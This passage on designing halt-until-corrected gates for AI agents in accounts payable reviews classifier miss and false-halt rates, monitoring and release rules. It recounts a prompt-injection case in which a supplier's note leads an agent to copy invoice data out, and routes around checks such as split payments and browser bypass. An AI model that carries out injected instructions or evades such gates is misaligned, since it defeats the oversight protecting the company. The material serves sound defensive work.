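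Models can also flag too many actions as unsafe. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether AI agents follow policies, a model marked 77 per cent of about 200 cases as violations, while two human annotators marked 20 per cent. In the earlier *AgentTrust* paper, adding a model to the rules cut missed dangerous actions from 5.4 to 0.8 per cent on one test but raised false halts from 2.3 to 9.0 per cent. The later version counted the model's flags only when its confidence was high. On a different test, misses fell from 6.1 to 0.9 per cent and false halts stayed at 2.1 per cent.

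Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code made the opposite trade-off. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff, but missed 17 per cent of 52 actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Fifty-two cases is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that a company shouldn't rely on a model to infer authority that it could look up in a register. Anthropic has since added "hard denies", categories of action the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company.

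Rules complement a model better than a second model does, because rules and models tend to miss different actions. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested *AgentTrust*'s rules and several models on 560 actions that a gate should block. The rules missed 13.4 per cent and one model missed 10.5 per cent. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss about 1.4 per cent of the actions (0.134 × 0.105), and they both missed 1.3 per cent. Two models that each missed 10.5 per cent would both miss 1.1 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated, but they both missed 5.2 per cent.

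These results may overstate how well the rules work. *AgentTrust* tests its rules mostly on cases written by its own team, which had used some of them to improve the rules. The rules missed 52.9 per cent of cases from an unfamiliar field. Nobody in the study tried to defeat both checks at once, as a fraudster might.

A sensible division is to use fixed rules to check the payment limit, the confirmed account and the current owner, and a model to check anything that someone would otherwise have to read and interpret. Either check should be able to halt the payment, even if the other passes it.

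### Harmless steps that add up

Both kinds of check can fail if they look at each step alone. Hossain and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an AI agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and copies the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. This action is forbidden only because of where the file's contents came from, since the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the filename is ordinary.

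Hossain and colleagues' monitor addresses this by recording every file that went into a new one, directly or through earlier files, so report.csv carries the label of the raw invoices wherever it goes. In tests, the monitor detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. When the researchers used it as a gate, the share of unsafe actions that one agent completed fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent.

Showing the same history to people helped less. In a study with 80 volunteers, those who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55 per cent of unsafe requests. A full chronological log reduced this to 32.5 per cent, and a display that linked the relevant steps reduced it to 24.2 per cent. The difference between the log and the linked display could be due to chance.

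A payment limit has the same weakness as a check on single files. If the company halts payments above $25,000, twelve invoices of $20,000 each would pass one at a time and add up to $240,000. A running total for each supplier would catch them. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for military AI, generalises this into an "irreversibility budget". Each action a gets a score ι(a) between 0 for fully reversible and 1 for fully irreversible, and the system adds up the scores as it goes:

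I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

When the total reaches a set limit, a human must authorise the agent again. The budget would catch a long series of slightly risky actions, but not the auditor's file, where one ordinary-looking action does all the harm.

Counting errors per action can hide such failures too. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and the last one leaks the invoices. Only 2 per cent of its actions were harmful, but the whole task failed. *G-CARB* (2026), which studies this kind of dilution, also proves that a gate can't separate a harmful sequence from a harmless one if both produce the same risk scores, so it has to stop both at the same rate. Moving the threshold doesn't change this. The gate needs information that distinguishes the two sequences.

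Some checks miss harm even within a single step because the request doesn't reveal its effects. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked Claude Code to run a deployment tool, and the agent ran exactly that command. Anthropic's classifier allowed the command, but the tool also overwrote the project's source code. The researchers' alternative was to run the command in an isolated copy first and show the approver what had changed.

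### How many halts are justified?

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false halts if unsafe actions are rare. Suppose a company's AI systems propose 10,000 actions a day, of which 50 (0.5 per cent) are unsafe. The check halts 95 per cent of the unsafe actions and 2 per cent of the safe ones. On an average day, it halts 47.5 unsafe actions and 199 safe ones, so only about 19 per cent of the halts are justified.

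In general, if p is the share of actions that are unsafe, s the share of those that the check catches, and f the share of safe actions that it wrongly halts, then

share of halts that are justified = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

With s at 95 per cent and f at 2 per cent, at least half of the halts are justified only if p is about 2.1 per cent or higher. The company can raise p to that level by checking only the riskier actions.

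Suppose the company checks only changes to bank details and large payments, which make up 1,000 of the 10,000 actions and include 45 of the 50 unsafe ones. False halts fall from 199 to about 19, and 69 per cent of halts are now justified. But the check misses about two of those 45 unsafe actions, and the other five go through unchecked. If the company had picked 1,000 actions at random, only 19 per cent of halts would still be justified, and about 45 unsafe actions would get through.

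Making the check less strict has a similar effect. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages, with a fast filter that errs towards blocking and a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The last two rows of the table apply Anthropic's error rates to the same hypothetical day. These rows only illustrate the trade-off, because the rates come from coding tasks and Anthropic measured false halts and misses on different sets of actions.

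| Check | Unsafe actions caught | Unsafe actions missed | False halts | Halts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical check, all 10,000 actions | 47.5 | 2.5 | 199 | 19% |
| Same check, 1,000 riskier actions | 42.8 | 7.3 | 19 | 69% |
| Anthropic's fast filter, all actions | 46.7 | 3.3 | 846 | 5% |
| Anthropic's full system, all actions | 41.5 | 8.5 | 40 | 51% |

A halt on an unconfirmed payment isn't a false halt just because the supplier really had changed banks. A company that counted such halts as errors would be tempted to loosen the check until a fraudulent payment got through.

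Narrowing the scope works best when the excluded actions are easy to undo. Anthropic's classifier skips actions that only read files, as well as edits inside the user's project, which the user can review and reverse. The hypothetical company could likewise let its assistant draft emails and sort invoices without a check. It could also keep a running total for each supplier to catch some of the smaller payments that the narrower scope excludes.

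## How does the halt work, and who can lift it?

Every action under a halt-until-corrected rule starts as *proposed*. Once the gate has *checked* it for an owner and for safety, it is *permitted* or *halted*. A halted action becomes *corrected* when someone fixes the cause, and then the gate checks it again. If it passes, an authorised person can mark it *released*. People can give up on a halted action, which makes it *cancelled*.

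A correction alone doesn't lift the halt, because it may be mistaken or, as in the supplier payment, may fix only one of several causes. An action that fails its second check stays halted.

This pseudocode, a program sketched in near-English, shows the gate's part of the procedure:

```
check(action):
    reasons = empty list
    owner  = look_up_owner(action)
    safety = test_safety(action)

    if owner is not exactly one authorised person:
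        add owner to reasons     # missing, timed out or conflicting
    if safety is not "safe":
        add safety to reasons    # unsafe, unknown, timed out or conflicting
    return reasons

attempt(action):
    reasons = check(action)
    if an earlier check halted this action and it has no valid release:
        add "not released" to reasons

    if reasons is not empty:
        record "halted", the action and the reasons
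        stop                     # the action has no effect
    record "permitted" and the action
    use up the release, if there is one
    carry out the action
```

The program allows an action only if each question gets its one acceptable answer, so any other reply halts the action, including a garbled one that no programmer anticipated. If the register lists the finance manager as owner but the payment system lists the purchasing manager, the action halts because the lookup returns a conflict instead of one authorised person. The action also halts if the gate crashes partway through, because the program never reaches its last line, which would allow the action.

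*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, likewise requires that a timeout, a network failure or uncertainty never be treated as permission. *ClawGuard* (2026) describes a system that puts an AI agent's unclear requests in a queue for the user. If the user rejects a request or doesn't answer in time, the system blocks it and logs the event.

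### Why the gate sits outside the model

An assistant can't reliably check its own proposals, because an email that misled it about the supplier's bank account could also mislead it about whether the payment was safe. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, compares using a separate check to the design of an operating system. Ordinary programs can request changes to the system, but only its core, or kernel, can make them, and it validates every request first.

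O'Reilly's *From Capabilities to Responsibilities* applies this to AI agents by not giving them passwords or other credentials. The agent can read records, but to change anything it must submit a proposal through a tool. A cleverly written email might persuade the agent to ignore an instruction not to pay more than $10,000, but the agent still couldn't make the payment because it has no bank login.

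The software that runs an agent is also a risky place for the gate. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. Five could pause for human approval before an action. In all five, if the agent had started two actions in the same step, the pause could hold one while the other took effect. A human who then clicked "reject" was too late to prevent the other action. Some frameworks also repeated an earlier action after a pause, or let an action finish after someone had cancelled the run.

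When Khan ran live AI models on unmodified frameworks, actions got past the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The fault did not show up in more realistic retail tasks because the models made their changes one at a time. Khan's remedy is a separate program that every action must pass through before it affects anything outside. It blocked all the measured failures and added about a millisecond to each change.

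The halt only works if there is no way around the gate. An assistant that can open the bank's website in a browser can bypass a gate on the payment software. Das requires designers to close such routes, but concedes that a software library can't prove it has covered them all.

Separating the gate from the model achieves very little unless the gate also has its own access to the facts, such as the record of the phone call.

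### What a release should cover

A release from the halt should cover one exact action, based on the current facts, until a stated time, because an approval can become outdated before the action takes effect.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called EffectMatch, which ties each approval to a described result, the current state of the task, an expiry time and a single use. In one of the paper's examples, an approval to mark invoice 4711 as paid stops working if the company later blocks the vendor, because the state of the task has changed. EffectMatch also marks an approval as used before the action starts, so that a program that crashes halfway can't use it again and pay twice.

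Marking the invoice as paid might also set off an automatic rule in the database that adds a notification nobody approved. Where the database allows it, EffectMatch makes the changes provisionally, compares them with the approval and undoes everything if they differ. Zhang and colleagues introduced faults into twelve business tasks. EffectMatch caught the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault, and let every fault-free run through.

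A company can't usually make a bank transfer provisionally. If the bank's reply gets lost, the company doesn't know whether the payment went through, and a second attempt might pay the invoice twice. EffectMatch calls this outcome indeterminate and holds any later steps that depend on it.

The person who approves an action also needs to see its consequences. In one case from *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a booking would forfeit $152, but the booking and payment details didn't show this, so the system requests separate approval of the loss. A release for the supplier payment should likewise state that the money is going to an account the company has never paid.

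The acceptable age of a fact depends on how quickly it changes. *Approved Too Late* (2026) treats the lifetime of an approval as something to estimate from the behaviour of the system under control. O'Reilly Radar's *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI* gives sample settings that abort an action if a price has moved more than 2 per cent or the agent's information is more than 30 seconds old. Thirty seconds would be far too short for information from a phone call to a supplier, which might stay reliable for a day. But the gate can recheck the staff list and the blocked-supplier list just before a payment.

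*DIR Architectural Pattern*, the specification behind O'Reilly's design, calls for discarding an expired decision instead of carrying it out late. The company can propose the payment again, and the gate then checks it from the beginning.

### How much should stop?

Most AI agents that pause for approval ask about a single command or request, according to a comparison of 15 systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Halting one action is enough if its defect affects nothing else, but the supplier payment needs a wider halt. If the gate held the $240,000 but let the assistant update the bank details, the company might pay next month's invoice to the fraudster.

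| Scope | When it fits | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | The defect affects only that action | One payment, such as a duplicate invoice | Everything else, including other payments to the supplier |
| Workflow | Several steps rely on the same doubtful fact | The change of bank details and all payments to that supplier | Payments to other suppliers |
| Whole interaction | Someone may have taken control of the assistant or its instructions | Everything the assistant is doing | Work by staff, including urgent payments by hand |

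A halt on a workflow has to include steps already running in parallel, or some actions will still get through, as Khan measured. Halting the whole interaction would be reasonable if the assistant reworded a halted payment and tried to send it through another program.

O'Reilly's design widens the halt automatically. Each agent can refer a limited number of cases to a human, such as three an hour. If it reaches the limit, the system suspends it and blocks new decisions until an operator intervenes. This contains an agent that has gone wrong, but it could also suspend one that reached the limit only because its cases were difficult.

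Some work has to continue during a halt so that the problem can be corrected. The assistant can read the supplier's contract and search the staff list for a likely owner. If the halt covers the whole interaction, staff do this themselves. The assistant shouldn't reply to the email about the new bank, because the fraudster may answer.

Moving to a safe state can also require an action, such as locking the supplier's record against edits. The company should authorise these actions in advance, because otherwise the gate could halt them too for lack of an owner.

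### Corrections, releases and overrides

A correction has to remove the cause of the halt. Some changes only make the cause harder for the gate to detect:

| Cause of the halt | Correction | Not a correction |
|---|---|---|
| No owner | Appoint someone who passes the five tests of an owner | Type a manager's name into the blank field |
| Approval from someone without enough authority | Get a decision from someone who has it | Split the invoice into smaller payments |
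| Missing evidence | Get it from a source independent of the request | Ask the assistant whether it is sure |
| Outdated decision | Decide again on the current facts | Put a new date on the old approval |
| Known violation | Change the action or cancel it | Look for someone else who will approve it |

If the correction changes the amount or the account, the gate has to check the result as a new proposal.

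The decision owner normally lifts the halt, but only if someone else supplied the correction. If she phoned the supplier herself and then judged whether the call was good enough, nobody else would be checking her work. If the halt happened because the decision had no owner, whoever has the authority to assign the decision must appoint someone other than themselves, and the new owner can release the action once it passes the second check.

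The assistant can't release its own proposal, and neither can the software's vendor, the employee who requested the payment, or a system administrator with the technical access to switch the gate off.

A halt shouldn't end just because time has passed, either. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that pauses before sensitive actions until someone approves, but developers can also configure it to approve automatically, so that an action can go ahead without anyone looking at it.

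An override lets the action proceed with its defect, so it should be harder to obtain than a release. Suppose the supplier's phones are down and a factory will have to close tomorrow if it doesn't get its parts. The finance director might accept the risk of paying without the confirmation call. She should record each remaining reason for the halt and why she accepts it, and her override should cover only that payment. In the pseudocode, the override would remove those reasons from the list, but any new reason would still halt the payment.

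Strictly speaking, nobody can override a halt caused by a missing owner. If a director has authority over the payment and agrees to answer for it, she becomes its owner, which corrects the problem instead of overriding the halt. If she doesn't have that authority, she can't authorise an override either. Overrides also make no sense for some known violations. For example, once the supplier has said that the new account isn't its own, paying that account can't settle the invoice.

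The log should record:

- the exact action and the version of the rule that applied;
- the facts that the gate looked up, and when;
- each cause of the halt, who corrected it and with what evidence;
- who released, overrode or cancelled the action, and why;
- what happened when the action took effect.

The gate should write its log entry before it acts, and an unavailable log should cause a halt. If the gate acted first and then crashed, the company could make a payment without any record of who allowed it.

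### When nobody can lift the halt

Khan's definition of a working stop requires that nothing take effect before a human decides. Khan deliberately leaves out any requirement that someone eventually decide, so a stop can meet the definition and still hold an action forever. A halt rule therefore needs a separate way to resolve cases where no one decides.

If no owner can be found, the case should go in turn to a list of named people, each with a deadline. The finance manager's deputy might have four hours and the finance director a day. The list should end with a post that the company always keeps filled. If the last deadline passes, the gate cancels the proposal. It can do this without a current owner because someone with authority chose that outcome when writing the rule. The company still owes the money, so the invoice must stay on its list of unpaid bills.

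The correction can also depend on the missing person. If only the departed employee could edit the register, nobody could appoint a replacement. Someone else should therefore have the authority to appoint owners, and that person should have a deputy.

Conflicting rules create a different deadlock. For example, one rule might require the company to pay invoices within 30 days while another forbids payments to unconfirmed accounts. The system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* applies the matching policy with the highest priority. If the company had ranked prompt payment first, a gate that worked this way would send the $240,000. It would be safer for any rule that halts an action to override any rule that permits it, whatever their ranking.

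The payment would still be stuck, and the company would soon break the 30-day rule. Haryanto's AAAI 2026 workshop paper, *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, proposes looking for conflicts between rules when people first register them. If two rules can't be reconciled, the system sends both to a named person. That person needs authority over both rules, or a purchasing manager could waive a finance check. Haryanto acknowledges that a ranking built into software may contradict the organisation's real hierarchy.

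### Three designs

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Business Events to Auditable Decisions*, describe a system from the business-software company Yonyou. It checks requests against an "ontology", a formal record of the company's people, things, permissions and rules. Three "hard stops" can halt a request:

- If the request mentions something that has no entry in the record, the system asks what the user meant and suggests the nearest matches.
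- If the user lacks permission, the system refuses and cites the limit.
- If a calculation would break the company's standard formula, the system holds it until someone resolves the conflict.

Each halt creates a log entry and shows the user what is wrong. But the permission check covers only the user's permissions, not whether anyone owns the decision. A clerk with access to payments could pass it even if the listed owner had left.

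Zhu and colleagues tested their AI model on 11 kinds of task, such as finding a path through a small artificial network, and it answered 93.8 per cent of the questions correctly. They report no test of the hard stops, which appear in an appendix about the full system they intend to build.

Haryanto's intent-governed loop comes closer to testing ownership. A responsible person writes an "intent", which sets out a goal, fixed limits, guidance for borderline cases and an expiry date. It names someone who takes over when an action goes beyond the limits. For example, a chief financial officer might let the system recommend spending only while the company has enough cash for six months.

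An AI model proposes actions, and a separate enforcer checks them. Ordinary code applies the fixed limits, and then a second AI model applies the guidance. The second model can stop an action that the code allowed, but it can't override a stop by the code. No action can go ahead without an intent that is still in force.

The paper's sample algorithm halts the model and sends the case to the named person, but it is incomplete as a halt-until-corrected rule because it has no step for receiving an answer, checking a correction or releasing the action. It also logs each decision after showing the action to an operator, although the paper's text requires the log entry to come first. Haryanto describes the work as a position paper and leaves building and testing the design to future work.

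O'Reilly's example gives the most detail about what a human can do during a halt. An AI agent in the London insurance market drafts a quote for a property worth £15 million. Its "contract", a file of limits that the agent can't edit, caps it at £10 million. The system rejects the quote and refers it to a senior underwriter, who sees the proposal, the information the agent used and the reason for the halt. The underwriter can override, modify or abort the proposal. Before an override takes effect, the system compares the current facts with those the agent used, and rejects the override if they have changed too much.

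Showing the underwriter exactly what the agent saw makes it easier to judge the agent's reasoning. In accounts payable, though, the reviewer would also need the result of the phone call, which the agent never saw. The article doesn't explain how the system confirms that the underwriter has authority over a £15 million property. O'Reilly recommends changing the contract if legitimate exceptions recur, instead of overriding it each time.

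The underwriting case is imagined, and the article reports no test results. The project page for *Decision Intelligence Runtime (DIR)* has working code for the design, and *DIR introduction* traces the design to two years of building and running an automated trading system. That experience is relevant but doesn't test whether underwriters lift halts correctly.

Researchers have tested gates more thoroughly than they have tested the people who lift halts. Das reports that a sample program passed all 58 of its tests, most of them based on an AI agent issuing a $50 refund. The program blocked refunds when an approval had expired or already been used, or when the destination had changed. Das, who has patents pending on the design, acknowledges that the tests don't prove it secure. They also don't show whether a finance manager with a queue of halted payments would make the right decisions.

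### The supplier payment from start to finish

At 9 a.m. on Monday, the assistant proposes changing the supplier's bank details and paying $240,000 into the new account. The gate finds that the named owner isn't on the staff list and that there is no record of a call to the supplier. It halts both actions, records "no owner" and "account unconfirmed" as the causes, and holds all other payments to this supplier. The assistant continues processing invoices from other companies.

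The old bank details stay on file. The assistant searches the staff list and suggests the finance manager, who can approve payments of up to $250,000. At 11 a.m. the finance director appoints her as the decision's owner and updates the register. The manager accepts and confirms that she has time to make the decision and is free to refuse. The gate checks the payment again and removes "no owner" from the list of causes, but the payment stays halted because nobody has confirmed the account.

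A purchasing clerk then rings the supplier on the number in the original contract, not the one in the email. The supplier's accountant says the invoice is genuine but the company has never changed banks. The clerk records the number, the time and the name of the person who answered. The call has turned an unknown into a known violation, so the finance manager cancels the change of bank details and the payment to the new account.

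The company still owes the supplier $240,000. The assistant proposes paying it into the old account, and the gate checks this as a new action. It finds one current owner, an amount within her limit, a matching purchase order and an account that the clerk confirmed during the call. The finance manager releases one payment for that invoice, amount and account, valid until 5 p.m. Just before payment, the gate rechecks her authority and the list of blocked suppliers. Neither has changed, so it sends the money. She then lifts the halt on the supplier's other payments, which will also go to the old account.

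If the supplier had confirmed the new account, the finance manager could have released the original payment after the second check. If nobody at the supplier had answered by the due date, she could have kept the payment halted and risked a late fee, or asked the finance director for an override.

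## Why would a risk manager stop by default?

Halting the supplier payment takes staff time and may incur a late fee, and the supplier may really have changed banks. A risk manager who halts such payments by default has to justify the time and the possible fee before anyone knows whether the email is genuine.

Much of the justification comes from banking. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021) updated guidance that the committee, an international group of bank supervisors, first issued in 2003. Several of the twelve principles support a halting rule, though none of them is one. According to BIS, banks should control their operational risks, and may turn to insurance where controls are inadequate and the bank can't reasonably avoid the risk. A gate is a preventive control because it acts before the money leaves, whereas insurance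 might repay some of the $240,000 after the fraudster has taken it.

The board's statement of how much operational risk it is willing to take (its risk appetite) should include boundaries that managers can monitor. Managers report breaches to the board after they happen, but a gate can prevent them.

The principles also divide responsibility into three "lines of defence". The people who run a business process manage its risks, a second group challenges how they do it, and a third reviews the whole arrangement independently. Risk managers usually belong to the second group. They can design the halt and question a release, but a risk manager who approved the supplier payment herself would be checking her own decision.

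A company that isn't a bank can use all of this, although adopting principles without implementing them achieves little. The 2021 revision followed a 2014 review that found banks hadn't adequately implemented several of the principles.

### The ownership argument

An appetite statement limits the risks that people may take, but doesn't show that anyone has agreed to take a particular one. The argument for halting a decision with no owner starts from this difference:

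1. Someone with the authority to accept an action's residual risk must do so before the action goes ahead.
2. If a decision has no owner, nobody with that authority has accepted its residual risk.
3. Therefore, the action should wait until someone does.

US government security guidance supports the first premise. Under NIST's *A System Life Cycle Approach for Security and Privacy*, an "authorising official" decides whether an organisation may operate an information system. Only this official can accept the system's risk, and they can't delegate that responsibility. A related control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, requires the official to authorise the system before it starts operating.

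A private company doesn't have to follow this guidance, but it has good reason to adopt the premise. A clerk with a backlog benefits from paying invoices quickly and won't personally lose $240,000 if one is fraudulent. Someone accountable for the loss has more reason to consider both the delay and the risk of fraud.

The same premise is also a problem for halting. If nobody has accepted the risk of paying the supplier, perhaps nobody has accepted the risk of not paying it either, and the supplier could charge interest or stop deliveries. The best reply is that someone with authority accepted those risks when the company adopted the halt rule. This is true only if that person considered the consequences of halting. The reply is reasonable for accounts payable but poor for the insulin device described earlier, which may have no safe state to wait in.

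The second premise is false as stated, because a company can accept a class of low-risk decisions in advance. For example, a finance director could sign a policy that lets the assistant pay any invoice under $500 if it matches a purchase order and the company has already confirmed the account. The director has then accepted the risk of paying a $400 invoice for printer paper, even though nobody reviews it.

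NIST's authorising official similarly accepts the risk of operating a whole system on stated terms, usually until a set date, and doesn't approve each thing the system does. Under US policy on government AI, risk acceptance also covers a whole use of AI. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* reports that the person accepting the risk must sign the agency's impact assessment.

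The premise therefore needs to be narrower: a decision has no owner if nobody with authority has accepted its risk, either individually or as part of a class. The finance director owns every payment that her policy covers. But three things could make such a policy unsafe:

- **A vague boundary.** If the policy covered "routine invoices", the assistant would decide which invoices were routine, and so would set the limits of its own authority.
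- **No limit on the total.** Small payments can add up to a large loss, like the twelve $20,000 invoices described earlier.
- **No current owner.** Even under an authorisation with no end date, NIST expects the official to go on understanding and accepting the risk. The finance director can't do that after she leaves, so her successor should have to renew the policy by a fixed date or let it lapse.

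The supplier payment wouldn't fall under any sensible policy of this kind, because it is large and the account is new.

Even with the narrower premise, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Waiting for someone to accept the risk makes sense only if someone will consider it and the value of their decision outweighs the harm from the delay.

### The cost rule

Let p be the chance that an action would cause harm, L the loss if it does, r the chance that a review during the halt prevents the harm, and c the cost of the halt. If the company lets the action through, it loses pL on average. If it halts the action, it pays c and still suffers any harm that the review misses, which is p(1 − r)L on average. Halting is cheaper when

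pL > c + p(1 − r)L

which simplifies to

**p × r × L > c**

Suppose the company would recover none of the $240,000, the review would expose six frauds in ten, and the halt costs $100, mostly in staff time. These inputs, like the others in this section, are hypothetical. Halting then saves money on average if the chance of fraud is above 100 / (0.6 × 240,000), which is 0.069 per cent, or about one in 1,440. For a $500 payment with the same detection rate and halting cost, the chance of fraud would have to be above 33 per cent.

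American courts use a similar rule, the Learned Hand formula, to decide whether someone was careless. A party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution whose burden B was less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies this formula to people who oversee AI systems. The cost rule also includes r because a review often fails to prevent the harm.

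The right value of p is the chance of harm from the halted payment, which is much higher than the chance for payments in general. Even if only 19 per cent of the gate's halts are justified, as in the earlier example of false halts, halting pays with these values of r and c when the possible loss is above about $880.

### When nobody can decide

The value of r depends heavily on who does the review. Suppose the chance of fraud in the supplier payment is 1 per cent. A decision owner who has someone phone the supplier might prevent 60 per cent of frauds, so the halt saves $1,440 on average and costs $100. A nominal owner who approves almost everything might prevent 2 per cent. The halt then saves $48 on average but still costs $100, so the company would do better without it. In this case, finding a real owner is worth up to $1,392, the difference between the two savings.

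If nobody can decide, r is near zero. The halt keeps the money out of the fraudster's account while it lasts, but it has to end. Either someone releases the payment unexamined, which doesn't prevent the fraud, or the company cancels it, which stops it even if it was genuine. So a halt for lack of an owner is valuable mainly because it makes the company appoint one.

A reviewer with full authority may still have no way to check the AI system's answer. Htin gives the example of a hospital whose AI system detects tumours from patterns that people can't see. A clinician can reject the system's finding but can't verify it from the same scan. Htin describes the burden of checking as approaching infinity, though in the cost rule it is simpler to give this kind of review an r near zero.

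People also trust machines more than they should. In a 2016 experiment that Htin cites, a robot that had already malfunctioned guided people through a simulated fire emergency. Every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route. Phoning the supplier reduces this problem, because the person who answers hasn't seen the assistant's recommendation.

A review can make things worse. Some participants in the discussion behind *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure* questioned the assumption that AI only adds risk, since it may also reduce human error. If a halt sends accurate recommendations to a tired clerk who replaces them with mistakes, r is negative. The company should compare the assistant with the staff who would otherwise do the work, not with a perfect reviewer.

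### Why the cost grows

The cost of a halt, c, grows with delay. Suppose it starts at $100 and rises by $50 a day. After ten days it is $600, and a halt of that length pays only if the chance of fraud is above 0.42 per cent. The cost can also jump. If a factory has to close because the supplier won't send parts until it's paid, the halt might cost $30,000.

| Hypothetical case | L | r | c | Halting pays if p is above |
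|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier payment | $240,000 | 0.6 | $100 | 0.069% |
| Small payment | $500 | 0.6 | $100 | 33% |
| Supplier payment with a nominal owner | $240,000 | 0.02 | $100 | 2.1% |
| Supplier payment halted for ten days | $240,000 | 0.6 | $600 | 0.42% |
| Supplier payment when a factory must close | $240,000 | 0.6 | $30,000 | 21% |

Once a halt has begun, only its future costs matter in deciding whether to continue. After ten days in which nobody at the supplier has answered the phone, the company can't get the $600 back. It should wait another day only if the chance of getting an answer is worth another $50. That chance falls as the company runs out of people to call, so a halt that was sensible at first may not be worth continuing.

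A company can also reduce c before a halt. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, recommend deciding in advance how work will continue without a failing AI system, for example by hand or under simpler rules. They argue that managers who won't switch off a system because important work would stop have the power to do so in name only. Both work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks. In the company's survey of 230 US banking professionals, about 72 per cent said they felt least prepared either to shut down a failing model or to report an AI failure to regulators. That figure combines the two answers, so it doesn't show how many felt least prepared for a shutdown.

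### Waiting before an irreversible choice

The cost rule compares acting now with acting after one review, so it leaves out anything else the company might learn by waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when the value of preserving it is still uncertain. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land today can still develop it later. Preservation is therefore worth more to an owner who expects to learn about its benefits than to one who ignores that possibility, even if neither minds taking risks.

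The OECD calls this "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Suppose the assistant recommends deleting old supplier records, which would save $50 a month in storage for five years, or $3,000 in total. There is a 5 per cent chance that the tax authority will ask for the records, and not having them would then cost the company $10,000. The company will find out within a month whether the authority wants them.

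If the company deletes the records today, it saves $3,000 and loses $500 on average (5 per cent of $10,000), for a net gain of $2,500. If it waits a month, it can delete them only if the tax authority hasn't asked for them by then. That gives it a 95 per cent chance of saving $2,950, which is worth $2,802.50 on average. Waiting is therefore better by $302.50.

If the company learned nothing during the month, waiting would cost it another $50 in storage and bring no benefit. The OECD therefore requires three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If a payment sits in a queue and nobody investigates it, it may meet only the first two.

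For the supplier payment, r already includes what the company expects to learn from the phone call, so adding a separate value for waiting would count the call twice. Waiting has extra value only if other news might arrive, such as a report from another customer that received the same email. Over a few days, that extra value is probably small.

Arrow and Fisher's reasoning also holds only if waiting keeps the choice open. Preserved land can still be developed next year, but the patient with the insulin device may not be able to wait an hour. When both acting and waiting can do permanent harm, there is no general reason to prefer waiting.

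### One error repeated across many decisions

The cost rule can also go wrong because it treats each decision separately. Suppose a company makes 1,000 payments of $500, and each has a 1 per cent chance of going to the wrong account. If the errors are unrelated, the company loses $5,000 on average and is very unlikely to lose more than $10,000. But if all the payments depend on the same software, there might instead be a 1 per cent chance that a single fault sends them all to the wrong accounts. The average loss is still $5,000, but the company could now lose $500,000.

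Duffus and May warn that an AI model can repeat a fault across thousands of decisions before anyone notices, whereas staff using earlier tools could often correct a problem before it spread. This contrast may understate the risk of earlier tools, since faulty non-AI trading software cost the broker Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars in 2012. The danger arises when many decisions depend on the same system, whether or not it uses AI.

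A shared fault makes it worthwhile to halt payments that are too small to halt individually. With r at 0.6, reviewing one $500 payment prevents an average loss of $3, less than the $100 the review costs. If the same review could reveal a fault affecting all 1,000 payments, it would prevent $3,000. To prevent that loss, the company would have to halt the rest of the batch, because discovering the fault after the money has gone doesn't help.

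Reviewing all 1,000 payments would cost $100,000, much more than it would save. A cheaper option is to halt a few, especially those that follow a change to the assistant or its instructions. BIS similarly says banks should use specific controls to monitor changes. A small sample would reveal a fault that affects every payment but could easily miss one that affects a single supplier.

A gate can have a shared fault too. If the staff list goes offline, a fail-closed gate could halt every payment at once, including payroll. The cost c is small for one late invoice but could be enormous if nobody gets paid.

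### The case for letting it through

Delay also harms people outside the company. A small supplier that doesn't receive its $240,000 may be unable to pay its staff. Suppose the delay costs the supplier $2,000. If the company counts only its own $100 cost, halting is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is 1 per cent. If it also counts the supplier's cost, the chance must be above about 1.5 per cent. The company will therefore halt too many payments if it ignores its supplier's costs, and too few if it ignores the victims of a wrong payment.

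The estimates are also very uncertain. Suppose the company has changed suppliers' bank details 1,000 times without a fraud. By a common statistical rule of thumb, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent. That limit is more than four times the 0.069 per cent above which halting saves money on average, so the company can't decide from even this perfect record whether to halt. Htin proposes that companies report serious AI failures and near misses to a central database, which would give them more cases to learn from. The company can also use an insurer's price as an estimate of the risk. If the insurer charges more to cover payments to unconfirmed accounts than the phone calls would cost, the company should make the calls.

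Uncertainty in an estimate matters much less when the estimate is far from the threshold. A risk manager who puts the chance of fraud at 1 per cent could be overestimating it by a factor of 14 and still be right to halt the supplier payment. She shouldn't pretend to know whether the chance is 0.06 or 0.08 per cent, but she loses little by choosing wrongly when it is that close to the threshold.

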